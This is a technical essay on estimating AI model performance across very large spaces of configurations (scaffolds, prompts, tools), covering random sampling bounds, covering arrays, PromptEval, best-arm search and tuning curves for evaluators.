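Manski's warnings mostly concern data that went missing for reasons outside the researcher's control. People who refuse to answer a survey about income may earn more or less than people who answer, and the researcher can't tell which from the answers alone. An evaluator is in a better position, because they decide which configurations to leave untested. If they choose at random, they don't have to assume that the tested configurations resemble the others, because random selection limits how different the two groups are likely to be.

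The evaluator draws each configuration with a probability equal to its share of use, w(c). The expected score of a single draw is then the sum of w(c) × S(c), which is exactly the average A they want to know. Some draws will score higher than A and some lower, and these errors tend to cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, limits how often they fail to cancel. For n draws and a margin d,

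probability that the sample average misses A by d or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nd²)

For 95% confidence, the evaluator sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the margin:

d = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n)

With n = 200, this is √(3.689 ÷ 400) = 0.096, so the evaluator can report an average of 0.40 plus or minus 0.096. The 95% confidence level means that at least 95% of evaluators who drew their own random samples this way would get an interval that contains the true average.

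Solving the formula for n gives the number of draws needed for a margin of d, n = ln 40 ÷ (2d²). The costs below assume $50 per configuration.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Configurations to draw | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 185 | $9,250 |
| ±0.05 | 738 | $36,900 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 | $922,250 |

The margin depends on the number of draws and how far a single score can be from the average. The size of the space does not appear in the formula. With twenty choices instead of ten, there would be a trillion configurations, and 200 random draws would still give a margin of 0.096.

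Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the most uneven scores possible, with many configurations at 0 and many at 1. Real scores usually vary less. Qwen's scores across the seven scaffolds in the earlier table were unusually uneven, and their standard deviation is about 0.15. If the 200 scores varied by that much, the usual approximation of 1.96 standard errors would give a margin of about 0.02. That approximation estimates the spread from the sample, whereas the Hoeffding margin holds for any pattern of scores.

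Neither margin holds if the evaluator drops some of the sampled configurations. Suppose 20 of the 200 will not run, perhaps because a scaffold fails to install, and the other 180 average 0.40. If the evaluator doesn't know how those 20 would score for users who got them working, the sample average could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.46, before any allowance for sampling error. If the 20 fail for users as well, each should score 0, and the average is 0.36. Replacing them with configurations that are easier to install would hide the problem.

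### Quantiles and the unseen tail

A random sample also gives good estimates of the quantiles that matter for ordinary use. The share of use that scores above 0.5 is an average of zeros and ones, so the margin of 0.096 applies to it too. To estimate the median, the evaluator can rank the 200 scores. The number of scores below the true median behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses, which is between 86 and 114 about 96% of the time. The true median therefore lies between the 86th and 115th lowest scores with the same probability. By the same reasoning, the score that separates the top tenth of use from the rest lies between the 12th and 30th highest.

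When only the prompt varies, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* that the 95% quantile of scores represents what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5% quantile what somebody unfamiliar with prompting might get. A sample of 200 configurations contains about ten beyond each of these points, enough for a rough estimate. Only about two lie beyond the 99% quantile, and there is a 13% chance that none do.

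Suppose that none of the 200 configurations scored above 0.70. Let q be the share of all use that does score above 0.70. A single random draw misses that share with probability 1 − q, and 200 independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰. The largest q that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no such score satisfies

(1 − q)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

At 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of use may score above 0.70. If every configuration has equal weight, that is about 15,600 configurations. For a sample of n configurations, this upper limit, q, is approximately 3/n, so tripling the sample cuts it to a third.

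If these 15,600 configurations all scored 1 instead of 0.70, the average over the whole space would rise by less than 0.005. But even one that scored 1 would raise the maximum, and a person who keeps trying configurations may eventually find it.

An evaluator must test nearly every configuration to rule out even a single high-scoring one. A random sample of n different configurations has an n ÷ 1,048,576 chance of including any particular one. To have a 95% chance of including the best, the evaluator must test 996,148 configurations, which costs almost $50 million. A sample of 200 has a 99.98% chance of missing it.

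In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error in software) in a security benchmark. After researchers at Project Naptime built a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

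The tail calculation supports the argument about the maximum, but a random sample still puts an upper limit on how common high scores are. That limit may be what an evaluator needs to judge whether many ordinary users will get dangerous help by accident. But it covers only the configurations on the evaluator's list. Before Project Naptime built its scaffold, no sample of existing scaffolds could have included it, and the 1.5% limit would not have covered it.

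### Which questions have an exponential cost

Could any method give an exact answer without testing every configuration? Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network describes a set of uncertain quantities, including which ones depend on which and how strongly. An evaluation fits this form because the ten choices and success on a task are all uncertain quantities, and success depends on the choices. Marginalising over the choices gives the overall probability of success.

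*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Cooper's 1990 proof that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would also be fast for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof encodes one of those problems as a network.

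Suppose a configuration consists of twenty on/off switches, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. The model succeeds only if the switches satisfy a long list of rules, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 7 is off". The average score is then the share of combinations that satisfy every rule. Calculating it exactly would show whether any such combination exists, because the average is above zero only if at least one does. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting these combinations is intractable even for some very simple types of rule. Approximating the count is also intractable for most of those types.

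Cooper and Roth assume that the person doing the calculation has the full list of rules. An evaluator has a more basic problem, because they have only test results and an untested configuration could have any score. The theorems show that even a perfect understanding of how the choices interact would not, in the worst case, make the exact average easy to compute. Many real networks are easier than the worst case because, as the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* points out, they often have structure to exploit, such as quantities that do not depend on one another.

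Random sampling can still be fast despite these results. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* sorts the problems by the kind of answer required. If the goal is to estimate an overall probability to within a fixed margin such as 0.1, simple random sampling works, as with the evaluator's 200 draws, and the number of samples needed depends only on the margin. No general method is fast if the estimate must be correct to within a given factor, such as between half and twice the true value.

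Suppose exactly one combination of the twenty switches works, so the true average is about one in a million. A sample of 200 will almost certainly contain no successes, and the resulting estimate of 0 is well within 0.096 of the truth. But it is useless for distinguishing a rate of one in a million from zero. An error of a few percentage points is acceptable to a company forecasting how often its customers will succeed, but too large for a company that runs a billion requests and fears a rare disaster.

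Sampling is also impractical when the margin of error must be very small. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that counting solutions remains hard when the permitted error is below a certain number of solutions. A margin of 0.096 permits an error of about 100,000 combinations out of the million. Getting within 10 combinations would require about 20 billion draws by Hoeffding's formula, far more than the million tests needed to try every combination once.

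Conditional questions can also take many runs to answer. An evaluator can easily estimate the average among users of one scaffold by fixing the scaffold and drawing only the other choices at random. The average among runs in which the model exhausts its context is harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance which runs those will be. The evaluator has to draw configurations, run them and discard the runs that don't qualify. If 2% qualify, 200 draws leave about four runs, and collecting 185 qualifying runs takes about 9,250 draws. Kwisthout describes the same method for networks, and the rarer the condition, the more samples it needs.

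Huggins points out that the difficult cases tend to involve near-certainties. Dagum and Luby found a fast sampling method for networks in which no probability changes by too large a factor when other quantities change. Similarly, an evaluator has little to worry about when each choice makes success only somewhat more or less likely. The danger arises when a single rare combination of choices turns near-certain failure into near-certain success.

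### Splitting the budget between configurations and tasks

So far, each test has run every task once under one configuration. The Hoeffding margin already covers how much such a score varies between reruns, because a measured score also lies between 0 and 1 and is correct on average. The margin would be the same if the evaluator ran only one randomly chosen task under each configuration and recorded a 0 or a 1. This suggests that running every task each time is wasteful when the goal is to estimate the average.

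At $0.25 per attempt, $10,000 pays for 40,000 attempts. The evaluator could test 200 configurations on 200 tasks each, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.096, or 40,000 configurations on one task each, which gives a margin of 0.007. But setting up 40,000 configurations is rarely practical, because somebody has to install the scaffolds, connect the tools and check that they work.

With a set-up cost, the best plan lies in between. Let V be the variance of true scores between configurations, and U the average variance of a single attempt within a configuration. If the evaluator draws n configurations and runs r randomly chosen tasks under each, the variance of the estimated average is

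(V + U ÷ r) ÷ n

More configurations reduce both parts, while more tasks per configuration reduce only the second. If each configuration costs F to set up and each attempt costs g, the most efficient number of tasks is

r = √((F ÷ g) × (U ÷ V))

Suppose set-up costs $10 and each attempt costs $0.25. If the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation between configurations is 0.15, then V is 0.0225, U is 0.2175, and r is about 20. Each configuration then costs $15, so $10,000 pays for 666 of them, and the standard error of the average is about 0.7 percentage points. If the evaluator ran all 200 tasks on each configuration, the same money would pay for only 166, and the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The pilot study supplies a rough value for V, and the formula still gives a good r if that value is somewhat wrong.

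If an evaluator gives every configuration the same 20 tasks and those tasks happen to be easy, every score will be too high, and adding more configurations will not correct the error. Drawing a new set of tasks for each configuration avoids this, but some tasks will come up far more often than others. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce this imbalance when pairing prompts with test questions. At each step they pick a prompt with the fewest evaluations so far, then one of the least-used questions not yet tried with that prompt. As a result, all prompts get roughly the same number of questions, and all questions are used about equally often.

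Estimating the tail requires a different split of testing between configurations and tasks. With 20 tasks, a configuration whose true score is 0.40 has about a 0.65% chance of solving 14 or more. If all 200 configurations had that true score, at least one would probably score 0.70 or higher by luck. Missing a high-scoring configuration is a worse error for a safety evaluator. A configuration with a true score of 0.75 has a 38% chance of solving 14 or fewer of the 20 tasks, so it may go unnoticed.

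This weakens the earlier calculation. If each of the 200 configurations ran 20 tasks and none scored above 0.70, up to 2.4% of use could still have a true score of 0.75 or more. With 200 tasks each, that limit falls to about 1.6%. An evaluator who needs both the average and the upper quantiles has to run more than 20 tasks per configuration or use a statistical model that pools information across configurations.

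### When the usage distribution is uncertain

Random sampling requires a distribution to draw from, and outside evaluators rarely know how people use a model. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 configurations with each of four scaffolds and finds average scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. If the scaffolds are equally popular, the overall average is 0.40. If the evaluator knows nothing about their popularity, the overall average could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. Drawing more configurations would not narrow that range, because it would remain even if the four averages had no sampling error.

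If the evaluator later learns that 70% of users have the best scaffold and 10% have each of the others, they can reweight the results without running new tests. The estimate becomes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.40) = 0.52. But the 50 tests of the best scaffold now carry 70% of the weight, so the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.096 to 0.139, about the same as for 96 draws from the actual usage distribution. Reweighting only the scaffolds also assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts, tools and other settings in the proportions that people use with each scaffold.

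A company with access to its own records has an easier method, which is to pick past requests at random and test the configurations that its customers used. Configurations will then appear in proportion to how often customers use them, so the company doesn't have to work out the million shares w(c).

Records are often incomplete, for example because some customers run the model on their own machines. Suppose 20% of use leaves no record, and 200 configurations drawn from the rest average 0.40. Without sampling error, the overall average would lie between 0.32 and 0.52. Adding the usual Hoeffding margin at both ends gives 0.24 to 0.60. Imbens and Manski, in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show that a slightly narrower range is enough, because the true average cannot be close to both ends at once. Applying their reasoning to Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.25 to 0.59.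 Most of the remaining width comes from the missing records, so the company would narrow the range more by surveying the customers whose use is unrecorded than by testing more configurations from its logs.

Even complete records cover only past use. If the company publishes the four scaffold averages, some customers will switch to the scaffold that scored 0.60, and those who want the most from the model have the strongest reason to switch.

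## Choosing configurations to test and predicting the others

Random sampling makes no use of what configurations have in common. In the million-configuration example, each scaffold appears in 262,144 configurations, and a scaffold that does badly with one prompt may well do badly with others. A test can therefore provide evidence about configurations that nobody has run. To use that evidence, the evaluator can spread the tests evenly over the options and then fit a statistical model to predict the remaining scores.

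### Covering every pair of options

A search tool, worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and automatic retries can each be on or off, which gives 16 configurations. Five runs are enough to try every combination of settings for any two features at least once. In the first run, everything is off. In each of the other four, a different feature is off and the other three are on. Search without retries, for example, occurs in the run where only retries are off.

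A set of runs that includes every pair is called a covering array. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that four on/off choices need at least five runs, and that the minimum for larger problems is generally unknown.

With ten choices of four options each, there are 45 pairs of choices and 16 ways to set each pair, so the array must include 720 pairs of options. Each run includes 45 of them, so the array needs at least 16 runs, and in fact more because some pairs must repeat. The run counts below come from the tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010). *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) shows that even seven such choices need 21 runs, which gives the lower limit of 21 for pairs.

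| What the runs include | Smallest array in the 2010 tables | Lower limit | Cost at $50 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of options | 24 | 21 | $1,200 |
| Every set of three | 112 | 76 | $5,600 |
| Every set of four | 508 | 304 | $25,400 |
| Every configuration | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about $52 million |

As the number of choices grows, very few extra runs are needed to test every pair of options together at least once. Adding two four-option choices multiplies the number of configurations by 16, but Colbourn and colleagues found an array that covers every pair for twelve such choices in 24 runs.

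Software engineers use covering arrays because most bugs depend on only a few settings. For one web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of failures and an interaction between two parameters caused another 30%. Interactions of up to three parameters accounted for almost 90% in total. NIST (2008) publishes ready-made arrays. The web server's percentages may not apply to AI models, because a success rate that moves up and down is a more complicated outcome than a crash.

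A pairwise design misses most combinations of three options. Ten choices with four options each give 7,680 such combinations, and 24 runs can include at most 2,880, or 37.5%. Suppose a model fails only when a large tool set, a low token limit and automatic summaries occur together, because the tool descriptions fill the context and the summaries then drop the instructions. The 24 runs probably won't include that combination.

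Even when a run includes the harmful combination, the evaluator sees only a low score, which any of the run's ten options could have caused. Twenty-four scores are also too few to estimate the effect of every option, which requires estimating 31 numbers even if the choices don't interact. A covering array therefore lets the evaluator look for problems with few runs, but investigating them takes further runs.

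A pairwise array's advantage over random sampling also shrinks quickly as the budget grows. NIST has developed measures of how many combinations an existing set of tests covers. By such a measure, 24 configurations drawn at random would cover about 79% of the pairs in the example, and 100 would cover 99.8% of the pairs and 79% of the sets of three. An evaluator who has already run 100 random configurations has little reason to run a pairwise array as well.

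### Balanced designs and mistaken causes

An evaluator can estimate the effect of each option with a fractional factorial design, which runs a carefully chosen fraction of all the combinations. In its balanced form, called an orthogonal array, every pair of options occurs equally often. NIST (2019) contrasts this with a covering array, where every pair occurs at least once. Covering arrays exist for any set of choices and are never larger than orthogonal arrays, which aren't always available.

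For ten four-option choices, a standard balanced design has 64 runs and costs $3,200. Each scaffold appears in 16 runs, and each prompt appears in four of those 16. The average scores of any two scaffolds therefore give equal weight to each option for the other nine choices, including prompts, tools and token limits. If the choices don't interact, the difference between the two averages measures the effect of the scaffolds alone.

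If they do interact, the design can blame the wrong choice. Take three on/off choices and a balanced design with four of the eight possible runs:

| Search tool | Worked examples | Retries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0.4 |
| off | on | on | 0.4 |
| on | off | on | 0.4 |
| on | on | off | 0.8 |

Suppose that search and worked examples together raise the score from 0.4 to 0.8, that neither helps alone, and that retries make no difference. The two runs with retries average 0.4 and the two without average 0.6, so retries seem to lower the score by 0.2. The design cannot separate the effect of retries from the interaction between the other two choices, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Running the remaining four combinations would solve it, because both averages would then be 0.5. With ten choices, the evaluator can't run the remaining million combinations, so they have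 to decide which interactions are plausible and pick a design that keeps those separate from the effects they care about.

### Filling in the untested cells

The designs above choose whole configurations. When only the prompt varies, an evaluator can run far fewer evaluations by testing each prompt on just a few of the questions and predicting whether the other answers would be correct. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to do this. It starts from a grid with a row for each prompt template and a column for each question, where a correct answer is 1 and a wrong one is 0.

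The method gives each template a number θ for how well it works and each question a number β for how hard it is. The chance of a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

If θ − β is 1, the chance is 0.73, and if it is −1, the chance is 0.27. A template with a θ one unit higher would raise those chances to 0.88 and 0.50. A better template therefore raises the chance on every question, and raises it most where the outcome is uncertain.

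Next, the evaluator collects a small number of answers using the balanced sampling described in the previous section, then chooses the values of θ and β that make those answers most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which a laptop can fit in seconds.

The simplest version fits a separate number for every template and every question, which is too many to estimate reliably from sparse data. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried calculating θ from a description of the template. One description counts features such as line breaks and colons. Another is a list of numbers that a language model produces from the template's text, shortened to 25. Templates with similar descriptions get similar values of θ, so an answer to one helps to estimate the others.

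The last step fills in the grid and estimates each template's score. The evaluator counts the template's correct answers, adds the predicted chances of a correct answer on the questions it never received, and divides by the total number of questions. Suppose a test has 250 questions, and the model answered four of the five it received with a template correctly. If the predicted chances on the other 245 add up to 151, the estimated score is (4 + 151) ÷ 250 = 0.62. Ranking the estimates for all the templates gives the distribution of scores, and the evaluator can read the median or any other quantile from it.

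Raw averages would give a misleading distribution. If all 100 templates had a true score of 60% and each were tested on five questions, about eight templates would score 100% by chance. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the best 5% of templates have a true score of 100%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They ran 15 open models on all the questions with each of 100 templates to get the true distributions, then hid most of the answers. PromptEval estimated the quantiles accurately from 2% of the answers, or about five questions per template in a typical subject. Two ordinary single-template evaluations would produce the same number of answers. For the median, 200 answers per subject were enough, but estimating the extreme quantiles usually took more. Even the simplest version of PromptEval did much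 better than raw averages on MMLU and two other benchmarks, though the advantage was smaller with 20 templates instead of 100.

The proof that the estimates approach the truth as the grid grows assumes that the formula is correct. But the formula cannot represent a template that suits some questions and not others. For example, asking for step-by-step reasoning might help with arithmetic and hurt simple recall, and a single θ cannot capture both effects. An evaluator who gave every template the same few questions of each kind might not notice this problem.

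The fitted numbers also apply only to the model they were fitted on. Within a subject, the best and worst templates differed by around 10 points for most of the 15 models, but which templates were best varied from model to model. An evaluator therefore can't estimate θ on a cheap model and reuse it for an expensive one.

Hua and colleagues found in 2025 that rigid scoring causes much of the measured spread between prompts, so an evaluator should check the scorer before fitting anything. Using a language model as the scorer adds another prompt, though. When Maia Polo and colleagues worded such a scorer's instructions in 100 ways, the ranking of the four models under test changed with 36% of the wordings.

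### Averaging over a fitted model

PromptEval's grid has only 100 rows, so the evaluator can predict each one separately. With a million configurations, it helps to calculate the average prediction without making every prediction, and with a trillion it is necessary. As the previous section explained, exact averages over such large spaces are hard to calculate in general. They are easy to calculate for some simple predictive models, including decision trees.

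A decision tree sorts configurations with a series of questions and predicts the same score for all those that end up in the same group. Suppose an evaluator fits a tree to 200 tested configurations. The tree first asks whether the scaffold is Y. If so, it predicts 0.20. If not, it asks whether the model has any tools, and predicts 0.35 without tools and 0.50 with them. Scaffold Y accounts for a quarter of the space. One of the four tool sets is empty, so the group without tools is a quarter of the remaining three-quarters. The average prediction over all 1,048,576 configurations is

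0.25 × 0.20 + 0.1875 × 0.35 + 0.5625 × 0.50 = 0.397

The calculation has three terms because the tree has three groups, and it would still have three with twenty choices instead of ten. The evaluator can also average over everything except the tools, which gives 0.31 without tools and 0.43 with them.

In 2014, Hutter and colleagues used this property of trees for functional ANOVA, which divides the variance of a model's predictions among the choices and their interactions. In the example, the scaffold explains 80% of the variance, the tools explain 15%, and their interaction explains 5%. There is an interaction because the tools make no difference in scaffold Y. In practice, evaluators would fit many trees to random resamples of the data and average the results to reduce the influence of any single odd test.

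If users are not spread evenly over the configurations, the evaluator weights each group by its share of use instead of its size. Multiplying the popularity of each option gives the wrong share when choices are correlated, for example when most people who use scaffold Y also turn off its tools.

The answer of 0.397 is exact for the tree, but the tree is only an estimate of how the AI system behaves. Suppose all configurations with one particular combination of scaffold, tool set and retry rule score 0.95, but the tree groups them with configurations predicted to score 0.50. They make up one sixty-fourth of the space, so a random sample of 200 contains about three of them, which the fitting procedure may treat as noise. The estimated average would be only 0.007 too low, but the highest predicted score would still be 0.50, even though 16,384 configurations score 0.95.

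### Predicting a missing cell

Yao and colleagues ran all 70 combinations of ten models and seven scaffolds, so their table can show what such errors look like in real data. Anyone can hide one score, predict it from the other 69 and compare the prediction with the actual score. The simplest way to predict the score is with an additive model, which assumes that a given scaffold changes every model's score by the same amount.

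The additive model can predict GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Hermes from the other scores. Sol averages 70.6 in the other six scaffolds. The other nine models average 66.0 in Hermes and 64.0 in those six, so Hermes seems to add 2.0 points. The predicted score is therefore 72.6. The actual score is 71.2, and an error of 1.4 points is no larger than one would expect from noise.

The same calculation fails for Qwen3.8-27B in Goose. Qwen averages 57.3 in the other six scaffolds, and the other nine models score about 0.3 points higher in Goose than elsewhere, so the predicted score is 57.5. The actual score is 25.9. An additive model could not predict this from the other 69 scores, because Goose works well for the other nine models.

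Hiding each of the 70 scores in turn and predicting it from the rest gives a median error of 1.8 points, so the method usually works well. But the error is 31.6 points for Qwen in Goose and 17.8 for Qwen in Nanobot. These two bad scores also make the predictions for Qwen's good scores too low, because they drag down its average. When its OpenCode score is hidden, for example, the method predicts 52.3, which is almost 13 points too low. Qwen accounts for six of the seven largest errors, and the other is Kimi-K3 in Claude Code. An evaluator who reported only the median error would badly mislead customers running Qwen about how reliable the predictions are.

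The evaluator hides the score before fitting because the score would otherwise pull the fitted value towards itself. Including Qwen's Goose result when fitting the additive model shrinks the gap from 31.6 points to 24.4. This effect can be much larger in more flexible models. A tree with a separate group for every tested configuration would match all the known scores perfectly but could still be useless for predicting new ones.

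In a large space, most configurations have no score, so the evaluator can't hide every score in turn. They can instead fit the prediction model to 80 randomly chosen configurations and check it against another 20. If none of the 20 predictions is off by more than 10 points, then by the rule from the previous section, up to 14% of configurations could still have errors that large, at 95% confidence. In Yao and colleagues' table, two of the 70 combinations were disasters, and a random check of seven would have had only a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

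The check can also correct the estimated average. Suppose the model's predictions average 0.40 over the whole space, and the 20 checked configurations score 0.03 below their predictions on average. The corrected estimate is then 0.37. Because the 20 were a random sample, this estimate is right on average even if the model is badly wrong, though a bad model makes it less precise. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.06, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.013. Averaging the same 20 scores without a model would give a standard error of 0.034 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. So, at least for averages, the evaluator can use the model to reduce noise without assuming its predictions are accurate.

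No correction of this kind extends to scaffolds outside the pool. The additive model can't predict scores for an eighth scaffold, because it estimates a scaffold's effect only from runs in that scaffold. An evaluator who assumes that the new scaffold resembles the first seven, whose averages range from 60.2 to 67.4, could be badly wrong, as GPT-4 Turbo's large gain in Project Naptime's new scaffold shows.

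A model based on descriptions, such as PromptEval's, is riskier in this respect because it will produce a number for any prompt. Someone could write a prompt in a style that none of the 100 templates used, convert it into 25 numbers and get a score that looks precise. Maia Polo and colleagues limit their method to a given set of prompts and acknowledge that choosing the set is now the main difficulty.

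### Searching for the best listed configuration

An engineer who wants the best of 64 configurations doesn't need accurate scores for the bad ones. Best-arm identification is a family of methods for this problem, named after the arms of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. A simple version tests all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half and uses the test runs this frees up on the rest.

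Suppose each round has 640 attempts. In the first round, all 64 configurations get ten tasks each. The best 32 then get 20 tasks each, the best 16 get 40, and so on until two remain with 320 each. The six rounds use 3,840 attempts and cost $960 at $0.25 per attempt, excluding set-up. The winner runs 630 tasks in total, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points if it scores 0.60. Dividing the same attempts equally would give every configuration 60 tasks and a standard error of about 6 points at that score.

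A predictive model can make the search more efficient. Shi and colleagues proposed searching for prompts in rounds of elimination in 2024. Maia Polo and colleagues combined this search with PromptEval's estimates, so that whether a template survived a round depended partly on the results of similar templates. On three benchmarks, the combined method picked templates that performed closer to the best one than the earlier method's picks did. The search can still pick only from the listed templates, and it may permanently drop a template that scores badly by chance in the first round.

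The results of such a search are a poor basis for estimating the average. Suppose half of the 64 configurations have a true score of 0.20 and half have 0.60, so the true average is 0.40. If the first round eliminates exactly the lower-scoring half, those configurations account for only 320 of the 3,840 attempts. The success rate across all attempts will be about 0.57, because the other 3,520 attempts went to the higher-scoring half.

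Giving each configuration equal weight removes most of that error but introduces a smaller one in the other direction. Suppose every configuration has a true score of 0.50, but after ten tasks half of them average 0.40 by chance and the other half average 0.60. The search drops the first group, so its scores stay at 0.40. The second group averages 0.50 on ten more tasks, which brings its overall score down to 0.55. The average over both groups is then 0.475 instead of 0.50, because further testing lowered the scores that were too high but the search never retested the ones that were too low.

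The evaluator can avoid both errors by calculating the average from the first round alone, when every configuration had the same number of tasks and none had been dropped. In the example, the average would then use 640 attempts, and the search would use all 3,840. The evaluator needs to measure the winner's score separately on new tasks, since the winner probably beat the others partly by luck. Another 200 attempts for this test would cost $50.

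## Estimating the best score from configurations nobody has tried

Retesting the winner of a search shows how good that configuration is, but somebody who keeps searching may find a better one. An evaluator who has tested 200 of the 1,048,576 configurations may want to know how high the best score will climb after another 50 tries, or another 20,000. The evaluator can estimate this from the 200 results alone only for a small number of further tries. Beyond that, the evaluator has to assume something about scores nobody has seen.

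### The tuning curve

A tuning curve shows how the best score found rises with the number of configurations tried. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) studies these curves for hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, such as how much the model changes at each step. The same mathematics applies to any search that draws configurations independently at random.

Let F(y) be the share of use that scores y or less. The best of k random tries is y or less only if all k of them are, so

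chance that the best of k tries is y or less = F(y)ᵏ

If 90% of use scores 0.60 or less, the chance that no try beats 0.60 is 90% for one try, 59% for five, and 48% for seven, so someone with seven tries is slightly more likely than not to beat it. The median tuning curve gives the highest score that half of all searchers would reach in k tries, which is the y that makes F(y)ᵏ equal to 0.5. About 0.69 ÷ k of use scores higher than y. A typical searcher's best score reaches the top 7% of use after ten tries, the top 0.7% after 100, and the top 0.07% after 1,000.

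The expected tuning curve uses the average best score instead of the median. Qwen's averages of 52.8, 61.2 and 63.3 after one, two and three scaffolds are the first three points of such a curve. Lourie and colleagues recommend the median because it is easier to interpret, since half of all searches score above it and half below. The average also depends on very high scores that very few searches find, so it takes more data to put a useful limit on it.

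The simplest way to estimate either curve is to treat the tested configurations as if they were the whole space. Lourie and colleagues show how misleading this can be by comparing two text classifiers. With 25 random tries for each, the second classifier overtook the first after 20 tries according to one standard formula and after 13 according to another. With a different 25 tries for each, the second classifier never overtook the first, and nothing in the calculations indicated that 25 tries were too few.

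Statisticians often measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results and checks how much the estimate varies. This works badly for tuning curves, because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one already found. In simulations, bootstrap bands meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so less often as the number of tries grew.

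### How far 200 tests reach

Lourie and colleagues found a way to bound the whole curve without assuming any pattern in the scores. Their method extends the calculation of the unseen tail, which showed with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of use scores above the best of 200 random tests. Similar limits hold for the second highest score, the third highest and so on. The evaluator calculates a range for each rank, widens the ranges until they all hold at once with the chosen confidence, and raises their ends to the power k. This gives a confidence band, with an upper and a lower limit on the best score for every number of tries.

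The upper limit soon becomes useless. Let q again be the largest share of use that may score above the evaluator's best, so that (1 − q)²⁰⁰ = 0.05. If somebody else now draws k fresh configurations at random, the chance that none of them beats the evaluator's best is

(1 − q)ᵏ = 0.05^(k/200)

The other person has even odds when this equals 0.5:

k = 200 × (ln 2 ÷ ln 20) = 46.3

So after 200 tests, the evaluator cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that someone with 47 fresh tries has even odds of beating the best score found. At $50 a test, the evaluator spent $10,000 and the other person would spend $2,350. After n tests, the corresponding number of fresh tries is about 0.23n. To rule out even odds for someone with 1,000 tries, the evaluator would need 4,322 tests, which would cost about $216,000.

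This is a cautious limit, and the evaluator's best score is usually less likely to be beaten than it implies. Before anyone runs a test, each of the 247 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the highest is among the 47 fresh draws is 47 ÷ 247, or 19%. But an evaluator who has just finished the 200 tests can't tell whether the sample was typical or happened to miss most of the high scores.

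A band for the whole curve covers even fewer tries, because it has to be right for every number of tries at once. Lourie and colleagues found that such a band takes about 6.25 tests per try covered at 80% confidence, so 200 tests would cover about 32 tries. Beyond that, the only upper limit on the median is the highest possible score, which is 1 for a success rate.

These calculations also treat the measured scores as exact. But some configurations score well by luck, so a measured tuning curve would climb even if all 200 configurations were equally good.

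### Assuming that scores level off near the best settings

To go further, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that the tests did not reach. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that scores vary smoothly near the best settings. At the top of a smooth hill the ground is almost flat, and walking twice as far from the summit loses about four times as much height. If only one setting matters, the values that score within e of the maximum therefore cover a range proportional to √e. With γ settings that matter,

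share of tries that score within e of the maximum ∝ e^(γ/2)

Suppose γ is 4. Halving the distance to the maximum then cuts the share of tries that get that close to a quarter, so getting there takes about four times as many tries. If the maximum is 0.80 and 1% of tries score above 0.75, the median search reaches 0.771 after 200 tries and 0.797 after 20,000. Under this assumption, a search a hundred times as long gains less than 0.03, whereas the distribution-free limit was uninformative beyond a few dozen tries.

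Real scores also vary between reruns, so the full formula, the noisy quadratic, adds normally distributed noise. The researcher fits it to the upper part of the observed scores to estimate the maximum, the number of settings that matter and the size of the noise. Estimating the noise separately helps the researcher avoid mistaking lucky runs for good settings.

Lourie and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, each trained 1,024 times with random hyperparameters. It closely matched the top 34% to 57% of the runs. They also retrained the image classifier 128 times with each of several settings. For all but the worst settings, the noise was close to normal and of constant size. They then fitted the formula to 48 runs from each model. The distribution-free bands became useless after 8 tries, but the fitted bands continued past 48 tries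 and contained the true curve wherever the distribution-free bands did.

Three cases can't show how often the fitted bands fail, particularly since the researchers chose by eye where the upper part of the scores began. All three cases varied training hyperparameters, not prompts or scaffolds. The formula can apply to other settings only if the score changes smoothly along each setting that matters and peaks inside the range searched. Temperature may meet these conditions, but the choice of scaffold doesn't, because nothing lies halfway between Goose and OpenCode. The token limit also fails if more tokens keep helping, because the best value is then at the edge of the permitted range, where the score is still rising and has no flat peak. An evaluator could fix the scaffold, tools and token limit and fit the formula to the remaining settings, but the result would apply only to those fixed choices.

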